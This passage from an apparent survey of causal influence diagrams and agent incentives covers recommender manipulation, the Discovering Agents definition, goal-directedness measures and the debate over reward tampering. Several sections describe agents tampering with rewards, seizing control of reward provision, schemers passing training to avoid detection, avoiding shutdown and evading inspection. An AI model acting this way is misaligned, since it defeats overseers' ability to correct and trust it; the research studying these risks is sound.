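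Carey recommends choosing between the two methods according to the danger. A path-specific objective suits designers who want to prevent manipulation but are happy for users to discover new interests. A penalty suits designers who know how the variable should behave and want the system to defend it, for instance by suppressing extremist material that other people have posted. The penalty can also be easier to measure. If it compares the overall distribution of moods under each policy, designers can estimate both distributions by experiment, without knowing how any one rater would have felt in two situations.

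In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues likewise count accidental side effects as incentives for influence, even when the agent's only objective is to act as randomly as possible.

Whether an effect is a side effect or a means to an end can also depend on how an analyst models the program. Carey gives an example from Paul Christiano, in which a Q-learning system influences the next state. That influence can be a means to reward if the analyst treats the whole system as one agent that maximises reward, but it is a side effect if the analyst treats only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate as the agent. The program behaves identically in both models, and the supposed side effect may be finely tuned to raise the reward.

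### Penalising shifts in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues object that a recommender can change users in harmful ways even if its designers stop it from reasoning about manipulation. They propose predicting these changes before releasing the system and penalising the suspicious ones.

Their method trains a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers how each user's preferences change and predicts how they would develop under a new recommender. Since nobody can say which changes are good, the researchers name two outcomes that they trust somewhat: preferences that stay as they were, and preferences that develop as they would under random recommendations. They then train the recommender on the sum of three scores for the items that users pick. The first score measures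 how well the items match users' actual preferences at the time, and the other two measure how well they match the preferences in each trusted outcome.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who become more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they hold certain preferences. A long-horizon recommender drove nearly all the users towards one set of those preferences.

| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
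|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised long-horizon recommender gets about 30% less engagement but leaves users much closer to the trusted alternatives. The sum is a weak measure of benefit to users, though, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise it. These figures also come from training directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained on the network's predictions instead, the penalised system still scored 15.52 with the simulated users, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one, whose score the network had overestimated at 7.17.

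The two added scores resemble path-specific objectives, since they value items by preferences that the recommender can't change. But users' actual preferences still determine which items they pick, so the recommender keeps an incentive to control those preferences. The penalty turns this into an incentive to keep users near the trusted alternatives. That may be too cautious, because people can change for the better in ways that neither alternative includes. The researchers also warn against a system that acts to keep preferences static.

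Both methods need a model of how the delicate variable would develop without the agent's influence. Carey cites the preference-inference work as one way to obtain such a model from ordinary interaction data, but that work relies on strong assumptions, such as a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, and its tests involved no real users.

In 2024 Carey acknowledged that few later projects had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. Most leading AI systems didn't use explicit causal models, and data on users was expensive. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt gives some hope because it implies that an agent must learn the causal structure of its environment to perform well under a wide enough range of changes. But real systems don't handle every change well, and any causal knowledge they have may be spread across millions of weights. The theorem also covers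 only what would happen if someone intervened. A path-specific objective can depend on what would happen in two incompatible situations at once, which an agent may never have learned to work out.

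## Separating the training process from the learned policy, 2022–2024

To draw an influence diagram, researchers must decide which node is the agent's decision. Until 2022, they did this by judgement, even though the choice can determine whether a program has an incentive or only a side effect, as in Christiano's Q-learning example. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) asked how to tell whether a diagram accurately models a training set-up. They were announcing the paper *Discovering Agents*, which defines an agent in a way that experiments can test, at least in principle.

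### Agents as systems that adapt

By this definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A definition based only on what a system actually does can wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the rock stops the water as well as any plug could.

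The researchers represent adaptation by giving each variable $V$ in a causal graph a second node, $\tilde V$, called a mechanism node, for the rule that produces $V$ from its parents. The resulting graph is called a mechanised causal graph. The mechanism node of a decision is the policy. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that the second rule would change if the first did.

An agent can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism but not to a one-off intervention on an ordinary variable. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues return to the gardener Mr Jones to illustrate this. If someone replaces his lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, he will change how often he turns on the sprinkler. If someone paints the grass green one afternoon, after Mr Jones has settled on a watering policy, his policy stays the same.

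Suppose a learning system faces the same situation many times and learns only from earlier episodes. A mechanism intervention changes every episode, and the researchers measure the policy once learning has settled. An ordinary intervention changes a single later episode, which the system has had no chance to learn from.

### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. Its new position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets it. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

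$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

If it goes left, the chance is 0.3. The table repeats the calculation for other floors and other places for the cheese.

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
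| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Making the floor much icier also changes the policy, so there is an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. A small increase in slipperiness, shown in the last row, leaves the best choice unchanged, so an experimenter who tested only that change could miss the second arrow.

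The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. An experimenter can confirm this by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice. The arrow from $\tilde U$ can't be removed this way, because the diagram has nothing downstream of the cheese that the mouse could want it for. That arrow does disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. An arrow that behaves like this is called "terminal", and it marks something the agent values for its own sake.

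### From experiments to a decision diagram

Three algorithms turn this reasoning into a procedure. For every pair of nodes, including mechanisms, Mechanised Causal Graph Discovery changes one node while holding all nodes outside the pair fixed, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second responds. It then runs the tests just described to find the terminal arrows. Agency Identification converts the result into a decision diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, this recovers $D$ as the decision and $U$ as the utility. Mechanism Identification converts a decision diagram back into a mechanised graph.

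The paper proves that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two agents share a utility | The algorithm merges two agents, splits one, or misses one altogether |
| Agents respond optimally to every change in a mechanism | An agent that never learns of the change looks like an ordinary chance node |
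| An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one | A switch for no reason looks like a response and adds a false arrow |
| Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms | The algorithm labels something else as a decision |
| Experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any way | No available change is big enough to alter the policy |

The mouse example illustrates the last row. If experimenters could never raise the chance of slipping above 0.4, they would find no arrow from the ice to the policy.

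The researchers consider the first assumption the most restrictive. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning violates it, because the person and the robot share a utility. The mechanised graph is still correct, but Agency Identification assigns all the decisions to a single agent. The algorithm also fails when an agent's choices affect its own utility only by changing how a second agent behaves. In that case, it labels both the choice and the utility as chance nodes.

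The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes in the graph. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the analyst leaves out only the blueprint, and the utility if the analyst leaves out only the readings. Similarly, in a study of tampering, if the graph included the settings of the reward function but not the reward, a system trained to tamper would appear to value the settings for their own sake.

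Running the procedure on a large system would take a very large number of tests. Twenty variables with two values each make 380 ordered pairs, and each pair could require testing under up to $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, settings of the other variables. Faster methods exist but need further assumptions. When a reader of the *Discovering Agents* summary on LessWrong asked about this, a co-author replied that the procedure's main value is conceptual. Describing an experiment that someone could run in principle makes it clear what a claim about an agent means, even if nobody runs it.

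Another commenter there objected that the procedure can't start until someone has divided the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms, and that a physical system doesn't come with such a division. For example, it isn't clear whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author pointed to an appendix that derives the division from repetition. In its example, a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, and its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. If the graph omits the first round's choice and winnings, this dependence becomes a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Roman Leventov objected to this answer too, arguing that a person, or any agent that reflects on its plans, can change its policy after a single event, so its policy doesn't stay fixed within an episode.

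### Where the predicted clicks come from

The most awkward case for the older method is a content recommender that Everitt and colleagues had presented as a success in *Agent Incentives*. The system earns reward for clicks, so it has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

The redesign rewards the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the new diagram, the opinions that the posts influence have no arrow into the reward, so by the path test, the system has no incentive to control them.

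*Discovering Agents* points out that the answer depends on how the developers built the click model. Developers commonly train such models on past users' clicks. Those users had already seen earlier posts, so the click data include the effects of changed opinions. If posts affected people's opinions differently, the data would change, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different recommender. In the mechanised graph, this is a path from the rule for how opinions change, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the policy.

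In an invented example, users click on 30% of gardening posts. They click on 20% of the first angry posts they see, but on 60% of later ones, because the first has changed their views. If a quarter of the angry posts in the records are first ones, the model predicts a click rate of $0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 60\% = 50\%$, and the recommender learns to show angry posts. If angry posts had no effect on people's views, the rate would stay at 20% and the recommender would show gardening posts. Its policy therefore depends on how angry posts change people, even though it is not rewarded for changing any particular user.

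Everitt and colleagues warned in 2021 that the click model must predict what the original user would click, and suggested training it on posts offered individually. In the example, this would give the correct 20%. But the diagram is the same for safe and unsafe click models, so the path test can't distinguish them. *Discovering Agents* concludes that analysts can trust the test only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of the non-decision nodes.

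This condition also matters for reward tampering. Suppose an earlier version of the agent learned to flatter its raters, and developers then train a reward model on those people's ratings and freeze the model. A new agent trained with this reward model can't alter it, but the agent's policy still depends on how flattery affects raters.

Leventov disagreed about where the mistake lay. He argued that the user model in the 2021 diagram is itself a mechanism, so the diagram had mixed the two levels from the start. He added that the disputed arrow is avoidable, for example by computing clicks with a fixed formula.

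### An actor, a critic and an overridden action

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, a critic that estimates the reward for each action and an actor that uses those estimates to choose an action. In 2019 Christiano used this design to question incentive analysis. An analyst might reasonably treat only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its utility. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The test would therefore show no incentive to control either, although the whole system clearly tries to.

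The algorithms find two agents, an actor and a critic. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $-(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when the estimate matches the reward $R$. The critic's policy responds to changes in how actions affect the world, while the actor's policy responds only to changes in the critic's policy.

Suppose that working earns 1 and tampering earns 3. The critic learns to estimate these values, and the actor chooses to tamper. The critic's estimates are equally accurate whichever action the actor takes, so the critic gains nothing from the tampering. The actor only follows the critic's estimates. Neither agent's utility alone explains the tampering, and the single-agent test doesn't apply to a diagram with two agents. A coarser diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent does show the incentive. In *Causal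 Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group of agents as one agent when the group's joint actions can be viewed as rational and goal-directed.

Mechanism nodes also clear up an ambiguity in the diagrams of agents whose actions a person can override. Langlois and Everitt had drawn the whole policy as a decision, with an information link from the rule for overriding actions. A reader could take this link to mean that the agent, before choosing, sees whether a person will override its action. The redrawn diagram has separate nodes for the agent's choice and the executed action, and an arrow from the overriding rule to the policy. Experiments can test whether that arrow belongs in the diagram for a given algorithm. It would be missing for Q-learning, which ignores the rule.

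### Frozen policies and a retraining experiment

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

*Discovering Agents* applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the frozen policy it produces is generally not an agent. An incentive to tamper, as the path test defines it, therefore mainly describes what training optimises. The resulting policy may or may not keep seeking reward in new situations.

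The words "in general" allow for exceptions. In their post on agency, MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. If the prompt describes a change in the environment, a frozen model may adapt to it without retraining. A co-author of *Discovering Agents* hoped to study what he called "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from design, training or evolution.

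The definition implies a test of whether training optimises tampering. In the gridworld where stepping on a tile makes rocks valuable, a trained agent might step on the tile and then fill the goal area with rocks. Researchers could then disconnect the tile from the reward settings in every episode and train a new agent from scratch until its behaviour settles. In the earlier 20-state example, this change lowers the value of the tampering plan from 25 to −5 and leaves the honest plan at 13. If the new agent leaves the tile alone, the tile's effect on the reward explains the original agent's visits. If the new agent visits the tile just as often, perhaps because it lies on the way to the diamond, the original visits were a side effect.

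Putting the original agent into the altered gridworld would test how the learned policy behaves, not why training produced it. A frozen policy that can't detect the change will walk to the tile as before and collect −5, even if it learned that route purely because of the reward.

Retraining can also reveal that a policy depends on how easily the agent can alter the reward function, even before any agent has done so. In the earlier one-step example, if researchers raise the success rate of tampering from 70% to 90% and retrain, the new agent should tamper where the original agent did its task.

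A negative result is harder to interpret. If the learner rarely encounters the tile while exploring, retraining may produce the same policy even though the optimal policy has changed. This violates the assumption that agents respond optimally.

### Games between agents and overseers

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) extend causal influence diagrams to several agents, using models they call causal games, and provide a Python library for them. Each agent's policy can depend on the others', so the mechanism nodes can form a loop. A loop may have several solutions, which correspond to the game's equilibria, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Analysts can therefore ask whether an intervention would raise an agent's payoff in every equilibrium.

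A small inspection game with invented numbers shows why this matters for tampering. An agent earns 0.8 by working. If it tampers, it earns 1 when the overseer doesn't inspect and 0 when the overseer does. The overseer loses 1 by inspecting, which prevents any harm, and loses 4 if tampering goes undetected. In the only equilibrium, the overseer inspects 20% of the time, so the agent's expected reward is the same for working and tampering. The agent tampers 25% of the time, so the overseer's expected loss is the same whether or not it inspects.

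Now suppose the payoff an overseer loses by inspecting falls to 0.4. If both sides know this before they choose their policies, the agent tampers 10% of the time in the new equilibrium, although its own payoffs are the same as before. If the loss falls after they have fixed their policies, the agent still tampers 25% of the time. Hammond and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to changes that only some of the agents can see, such as when the overseer learns that the loss has fallen but the agent doesn't.

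### Measuring goal-directedness in a fixed policy

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues criticise the earlier definition, which two of them had worked on, for giving only a yes-or-no answer, being impractical to run, and depending on how variables are labelled. If an analyst describes the mouse's world with the same causal structure but labels no variable as a mechanism, the algorithm finds no agent.

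Their alternative needs no mechanism nodes and applies to a policy as it stands. It measures how much better an observer could predict the policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function $U$ than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \big(\log \pi'(D \mid pa_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\big)\Big].$$

Here $n_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$, and $pa_D$ is what the agent observes before deciding. Each candidate prediction $\pi'$ is the most random policy that achieves a certain expected utility, and together the candidates cover every level of competence. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

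In this paper's version of the example, the mouse can see which side the cheese is on and doesn't slip. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and its average log probability is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score is 0 for any utility that the policy can't affect.

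Another test of the measure used a gridworld with a cliff. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the goal was widened from one square to three. A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a purpose. When the algorithm could search for any utility function that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest part of the goal.

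To study tampering, analysts could measure how goal-directed a policy is towards the settings of the reward function, but a high score would not establish that training optimised for those settings. In the earlier example, tampering also wipes a log file that has no influence on the reward. A policy that always tampers can be predicted perfectly by assuming that its goal is to wipe the log, so it gets the top score for that goal. The retraining experiment would show that training did not optimise for wiping the log, because an agent retrained in a world where tampering leaves the log intact would still tamper.

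The score also reflects only the situations that the policy encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different situations. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

Later work on language models has tried to separate a lack of purpose from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities when a larger task requires combining them. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use their abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes that try to read goal-relevant information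 from the network's activations before and after it reasons. In the behavioural tests, changing the environment without changing the task's difficulty had little effect on the agent, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it.

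## The dispute over what an incentive says about a trained policy, 2019–2026

Developers release the trained policy, and researchers disagree about how much they can infer about it from an incentive in the diagram. Some expect any sufficiently capable agent trained on rewards to tamper with them, while others expect most trained policies never to pursue reward for its own sake.

### A claim about optimal policies

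Everitt and colleagues make the most modest claim, that a missing path means only that no optimal policy gains by tampering, however capable the agent becomes. They expect the instrumental goals in their diagrams to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. They leave open whether this requires advanced causal reasoning, or whether an agent might tamper competently without understanding why it works.

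Everitt and colleagues also set aside goals that arise inside a learned model, describing their work as solely about outer alignment. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues had split the safety problem into outer alignment, which concerns the objective that training optimises, and inner alignment, which concerns the objective that the trained model pursues.

Suppose the gridworld's designers use a training objective that gives the agent no reason to touch the rock tile. Training might still produce a policy that always walks to the top right corner, because the diamond was there in every training level. If a new level has the rock tile in that corner, the policy will flip the setting and gain nothing by it. This doesn't contradict the claim about optimal policies, because the trained policy isn't optimal.

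### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue for the much stronger conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of whatever process delivers its reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

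Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent's experience fits two models equally well: a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which it is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which shows the agent that it can get the most reward by controlling what the camera records.

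This is the familiar path from the agent's actions through the observation to the reward. Cohen adds six assumptions under which an agent would find and use the path.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that a policy can do without working out its goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to plan differently |
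| It doesn't start out treating the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one | Chess, where "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores games |
| Testing the two models costs little | Agents that maximise only their next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give the agent secure control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room until its episode ends |
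| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent if winning is possible | An agent that is barely more capable than the people resisting it |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the assumptions about planning, plausibility and cost work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and testing the models takes one step that earns nothing. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then collect 1 per step. If the agent gives that model probability $p$ and has $N$ steps left, the test changes its expected total by

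$$0.4\,p\,(N-1) - 0.6.$$

With $p = 0.5$, the test is worthwhile if more than four steps remain. If $p$ is one in a billion, the agent needs about 1.5 billion remaining steps for the test to be worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out the people who might notice and switch the agent off. Cohen thinks anything short of secure control would be a poor strategy for an agent with a long horizon. He also doubts that less advanced AI systems would reliably stop it, because they would accept an offer of maximum reward for themselves.

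Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already proposed a design that removes the incentive to seek power in the outside world. The agent shares a sealed room with the person who gives it rewards, and its episode ends when the door opens, so no causal path runs from its actions through the outside world to its rewards. The agent could still manipulate that person, which Cohen considers bad but not disastrous.

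### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the objective training optimises need not become the trained agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default, because reward strengthens the computations that lead to rewarded actions, and these need not involve any thought of reward.

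In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens habits such as reaching for rubbish when it comes into view. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened any plan to do so. A capable robot may have a reason not to press it, because doing so would teach it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function for much the same reason.

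Some algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward if they explore enough. Turner argues that no general agent in the real world will explore that much, because trying every action would soon destroy it.

A large incentive may matter little without exploration. In an invented example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for working and 3 for tampering, and it initially tampers once in a million episodes. Over 10,000 training episodes, the chance that it ever tampers is about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs, REINFORCE learns only from rewarded work, which makes tampering slightly less likely.

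Turner also answers the argument that training selects agents for high reward. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects as strongly for reaching the goal, or for reaching red things, as for getting reward. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but few people aim for it.

Turner accepts in the essay that AIXI, an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize its reward, and he expects trained agents to have some weaker, secondary values about reward. A 2023 note restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Turner had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model.

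### Replies about planning, generalisation and selection

*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest cases are agents with a built-in planner that predicts the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Turner's point about reinforced habits doesn't apply to such a planner, which can choose to tamper the first time it predicts that tampering would yield the most reward.

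Cohen extends this to agents that have no explicit planner but must work out their task as they go. An agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen accepts that a chess program may never consider anything but winning, which he describes as an enormous bias towards the distal model. He and Turner agree about chess but disagree about whether a general agent could succeed with a bias that strong.

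They also differ about what happens in new situations. Suppose a star in a video game is always at the right-hand edge during training, so the policy could have learned either to reach the star or to go right. Cohen expects an advanced agent to try one and switch if no reward comes, and he thinks agents that can't do this will be less capable. But an agent can do this only if it still sees rewards, and a policy that developers have trained offline and frozen may not.

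Cohen replies that evolution is slow and learns only from real lives. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test a policy in imagined situations. It could prepare a policy for a world with sperm banks before any existed, which evolution could not do for people. It could also reinforce tampering that the agent has only simulated, so the one-in-a-million case above would no longer offer protection.

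Language models raise a further difficulty for Turner's argument. They are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so a plan to seek reward can occur early in that training and be reinforced. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

Another approach weakens the assumption of optimality. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) describes a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assumed only that a trained agent learns some goal compatible with its training and concluded that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that this replaces one idealisation with another. He himself argues that agents gain by weakening human control, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size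 isn't enough to make a prediction. A path in an influence diagram isn't enough either, because it doesn't show the size of the incentive.

### Incentives as selection pressure

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat reward-seeking as one of several possible results of the same training. They also draw a causal graph, but the outcome of interest is how much influence a "cognitive pattern", meaning any computation in the model that affects its actions, has on the deployed model's behaviour. A pattern tends to gain influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it.

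Their example is a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from a reward model. A model motivated to get reward would do as well as possible in this training. So would a model with a long-term goal, such as gaining power, if it sees that it must earn reward to be deployed. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a model a schemer. A well-tuned mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, could produce the same behaviour. *What goals will AIs have?* similarly lists reward and things correlated with reward as separate hypotheses about what a trained model might pursue.

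On this view, an incentive to tamper means that training will strengthen tampering if it occurs. The model's final behaviour also depends on its starting point, including its habits from pretraining and how easily the network can represent each motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without using certain hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. A model might also get caught using a crude hack early on and never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. These cases fit Turner's account. But a model that keeps meeting new kinds of task may do better with a general motivation to get reward than with a separate habit for each task, which favours Cohen's account.

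Training can also favour the pursuit of something that has no effect on the reward. For example, a model might be motivated to raise the reward figure in a log file. Training doesn't use the file, so the model has no incentive to control it under the path test, and a model that only edited the file would gain no influence. But if the model can't access the file, its best way to raise the figure is to pass more tests, so training will strengthen the motivation. The model may edit the file once it gets access.

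This limits what a change to the training objective can achieve. If developers reward a model for its steps, as judged by an overseer, instead of for outcomes, they weaken selection for motivations aimed at those outcomes. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, however, this does not reduce selection for schemers, which would take whatever steps the overseer approves of. The path test correctly shows that the new objective contains no incentive to control later outcomes, but a policy trained on it could still have a long-term goal.

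Oliver Habryka objected in a comment that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. Another reader was unsure how the model applies to systems that keep learning after release, since selection would then never stop. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), agrees that reflection might even be the dominant cause of those motivations, and adds that they may change during deployment as AI systems get better at remembering and at communicating with one another.

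### Intending to tamper

A trained policy may alter its reward function in order to get reward, or as a side effect of something else. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues separate the two by refining the notion of intent behind path-specific objectives, which asks whether the agent would still have reason to prefer its policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $Y$ a set of variables. The central condition is

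$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

where the right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when $Y$ takes the values it would have had under $\pi$. No smaller set may satisfy the condition, which keeps side effects out of $Y$. The full definition also allows an agent to intend an outcome only in certain circumstances.

The earlier choice between working and tampering shows how intention differs from an instrumental control incentive. The optimal agent has an incentive to control the reward function whether tampering succeeds 70% or 90% of the time, but it acts because of that incentive only at 90%. At 70%, it works and expects a reward of 0.8. If the function were sure to stay intact, tampering would earn nothing and the agent would still work, so it doesn't intend to keep the function intact. At 90%, it tampers and expects 0.9. It intends the alteration,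 because if the function were going to be altered just as often without its help, it would work instead and expect 0.98.

Ward and colleagues nevertheless prove that the graphical path test for incentives is also sound and complete for intention. When the test is used for intention, though, the graph represents the agent's own beliefs, and the utility is the agent's own. In one of their examples, a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Likewise, a missing path in the designers' diagram doesn't rule out an intention to tamper if the policy has learned a different goal.

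Since researchers can't easily read a model's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. They guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. This test gives the same answer as the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and switches policies only for a strict gain.

They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game. An agent trained with the coin always at the far right had learned to run right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did adapt. In another example, GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it gave advice about aspirin instead, which implies that it had intended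 the user to get an ambulance.

The test can mislead when the change to the prompt does more than guarantee the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but a simpler explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to the danger.

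In the gridworld, researchers could fix the rock setting at $+1$ and show the agent that it will stay there. The agent should then skip the tile if it used to go there to flip the setting, but keep its route if it was only crossing the tile on its way to the diamond. Unlike the retraining experiment, this tests why an already trained policy visits the tile, but it works only if the policy can adapt to what it is shown.

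### Tampering without an incentive, and refraining despite one

A policy can tamper even if its training objective gives it no incentive to. It may do so by accident, like the policy that walks to the corner, or on purpose, because it has learned another goal. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's suggestion that the rubbish-collecting robot, which doesn't value reward, would probably still want control over its button, if only to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

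A policy can also have an incentive to tamper and not do so. Honest work may earn more reward, as in the 70% case, or the policy may never have discovered tampering. Its horizon may be too short, or it may predict that people would stop it or that tampering would change its goals. Su (2026) argues more generally in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

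None of these cases contradicts the modest claim, which concerns only optimal policies. Cohen's argument is harder to test, because an agent that refrains from tampering counts against it only if all six assumptions hold, and few existing systems come close to meeting them. Turner's position is similarly hard to refute, because it also predicts that a model will tamper more if developers reward it for tampering. Evidence against his position would be a model that started pursuing reward itself after ordinary training.

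### Observations on which the positions disagree

The table compares what each position implies for cases that researchers could in principle observe.

| Situation | Cohen | Turner | Mallen and Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could gain by tampering but never did so in training | It investigates and tampers, if the six assumptions hold | It usually carries on with the task | It depends on which motivation training produced |
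| The agent must choose between reward and the completed task | It chooses reward | It chooses the task | A reward-seeker chooses reward, while a schemer may decline in order to avoid detection |
| Training has sometimes rewarded tampering | The agent learns that reward comes from the proximal process and looks for other ways to control it | The agent tampers more in similar situations | Every motivation that leads to tampering gains influence |
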